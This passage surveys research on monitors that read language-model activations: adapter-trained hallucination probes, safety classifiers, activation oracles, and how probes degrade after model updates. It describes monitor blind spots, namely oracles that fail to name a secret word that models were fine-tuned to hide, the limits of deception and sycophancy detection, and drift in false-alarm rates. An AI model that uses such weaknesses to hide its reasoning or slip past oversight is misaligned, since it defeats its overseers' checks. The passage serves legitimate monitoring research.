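In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used adapters in probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. The probe reads the layer at 95% of the model's depth, and the adapters sit in all the layers before it. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled about 25,000 training responses using web search. The labels are noisy, since a human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

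The table compares plain linear probes with adapter-trained ones on Llama-3.3-70B. "Caught" is the share of hallucinations (or, in mathematics, wrong solutions) that the probe detects at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Test set | Linear, AUROC | Adapters, AUROC | Linear, caught | Adapters, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.867 | 0.905 | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| Long medical answers | 0.873 | 0.906 | 64.8% | 71.2% |
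| Trivia answers | 0.948 | 0.983 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.864 | 0.875 | 68.8% | 64.8% |

Adapters helped on all three kinds of factual answer. In mathematics, which the training data did not cover, they slightly improved the overall ranking but caught fewer wrong solutions. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B they caught more (69.1%, against 57.4% without them), so the drop may be specific to one model.

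The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the adapters, because frozen probes work poorly on a layer so near the output. In the LayerMix tests, the best single layer beat the last one by 0.034 AUROC, almost as much as adapters gained here on long answers. The choice of layer matters less for an adapter-trained probe, since training can change the layers below it. A frozen probe on a better layer, or on several, would have been a stronger baseline.

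Adapters also change what the model writes, because one forward pass produces both the answer and the probe's score. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues recommend training on

(1 − λ)·(probe loss) + λ·(KL divergence between the adapted and the original model)

On Llama-3.1-8B with λ = 0.5, the KL divergence was only 0.005, and a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time. AUROC on long factual answers was still 0.890, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe. Some adapters trained with little regularisation made the model more likely to admit uncertainty. That may be welcome, but it means fitting the monitor changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure. A developer could avoid all side effects by running the adapted model as a second copy alongside the original, which would roughly double the computation.

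### Full fine-tuning

Training every weight in the network doesn't reliably improve a monitor further. In the TACIT experiments, full fine-tuning did no better overall than a frozen readout of many layers. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, mostly at the company Fiddler AI, compared full fine-tuning with adapters in two 400-million-parameter models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points on data like the training set. When they used the same search to tune the learning rates for both methods on one of the models, the encoder, the gap closed. On the other model, training the adapter version to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict added 4.0 points and also closed the gap, while training it to write a meaningless sentence of the same length did not.

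The larger problem was unfamiliar data. All the trained classifiers beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on familiar data but trailed it by 8 to 23 points on adversarial jailbreaks. They also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the size of the underlying model matters more for unfamiliar inputs than the number of layers retrained. It doesn't show that fine-tuning itself hurts generalisation, because the larger model has twenty times as many parameters.

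### Activation oracles

An activation oracle replaces the small classifier with a whole language model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions in plain language about the original models' activations. Training changes only adapters in the copy, so the monitored model stays as it was. Using an oracle takes four steps:

1. Run the monitored model on a text and store the activations v_1, …, v_K of chosen tokens at one layer.
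2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer's number, K placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this statement true?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each stored vector to the activations h_i at its placeholder: h_i + ‖h_i‖·v_i/‖v_i‖.
4. Let the oracle process the rest of its layers and write an answer.

The formula makes each added vector as long as the activations already at that position. Vectors from different depths can differ greatly in length, and this scaling removes those differences.

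Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. Its tasks were to describe a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words before or after the chosen tokens. Each example used activations from a single layer, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's depth. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. It often gives wrong answers without expressing any uncertainty.

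Giving an oracle activations from several layers at once seems to help with unfamiliar questions. In a preliminary test on Qwen3-4B, the prompt contained the same tokens' activations from three or six layers, one layer after another. On seven classification tasks absent from training, average accuracy rose from about 65% to 72% with three layers and to as much as 76% with six. Extra layers made little difference on familiar tasks.

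The gains were largest for simple questions, such as whether a text is in English or whether a sentence is about one person. Accuracy on these questions rose from around 60% to between 80% and 90% with six layers. The answers may be easiest to read at a depth that the single-layer oracle did not receive, in which case one better-chosen layer would do as well. The test did not check this by training an oracle on an early layer alone. It also included no safety tasks, and tiny changes in wording could reverse the oracles' answers.

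Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) varied the single layer in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The original oracle scored 0.244 on their benchmark. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 of Qwen3-8B added 0.025, and using layers 21 to 25 together added 0.05. If both gains are relative to layer 18, the four extra layers contributed about as much as the better choice of layer. Bauer and colleagues still recommend one layer at about 65% depth, because they say it gives most of the benefit and extra layers lengthen the prompt and slow training.

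Oracles have not yet been shown to justify their extra computation in monitors that use one fixed question. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A linear probe on six layers of Qwen3-4B needs about 31,000 operations per token. An oracle the size of Qwen3-4B needs roughly 8 billion for each of the six placeholders per token, before it starts to write an answer. Oracles are more useful for open-ended investigation, where the right question isn't known in advance.

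### Whose knowledge the monitor reports

The more a monitor can learn, the less its output reveals about the model it reads. An activation oracle may answer from its own knowledge, or reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and infer the answer from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested this with logic and arithmetic problems, in versions with and without all the necessary information. They inserted the same words into the model's reasoning in both versions, so the oracle received activations from identical tokens but different contexts. It gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. On topics censored in China, an oracle without any activations did as well as or better than one with them, because it was built from a Qwen model that had already learned the facts.

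An oracle can perform poorly partly because of how developers score it. Jakkli and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 for an oracle detecting sycophancy, while a probe reached 0.77, though on the data it was trained on. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle nearly always answered "No", which gave it an accuracy of 50%, but its relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" still ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. A monitor should therefore use those probabilities instead of the written answer.

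Training can also teach an oracle to omit information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word, then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret. The researchers had expected each oracle to specialize in its own model's secret. Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. These oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but was never the right answer.

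The same ambiguity affects adapters and retrained layers. Obeso and colleagues ran adapter-trained probes on text written by other models, and AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be available from the text and the reading model's own knowledge, without access to the internal state of the model that wrote it. This isn't a problem for a monitor that flags false statements or dangerous requests. But a deception monitor has to determine whether the model believes what it says, which a network trained to recognise falsehoods can't do.

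### After a model update

Developers often update deployed models, which can invalidate any monitor that reads activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, then changed the models without retraining the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Bakker and Louizos also found that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.08 to 0.10 after the model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

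The information usually survives in a different direction. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through both versions of the model, fits a matrix A so that A·h_new is close to h_old, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though Duan counted a case as repaired if the probe regained half of the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC of 0.70.

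A monitor's false-alarm rate can rise sharply after a model update even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and then switched to updated public models. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their main comparisons, but in the worst case the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate. Realigning the activations often did not, so a developer who uses Duan's repair should also check the threshold.

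Neither study tested end-to-end monitors, but a retrained branch receives the same shifted activations as a probe. If realignment fails, the developer has to retrain hundreds of millions of weights per layer instead of a few thousand. Training a model against a monitor may also change the activations the monitor reads, although *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that freshly trained probes could still detect the targeted properties after such training.

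Retraining an activation oracle takes longer than refitting a probe. The original training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. But Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on, so an update doesn't always require retraining. Given the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found, a developer should test the old oracle on the updated model before replacing it with one trained on the new activations.
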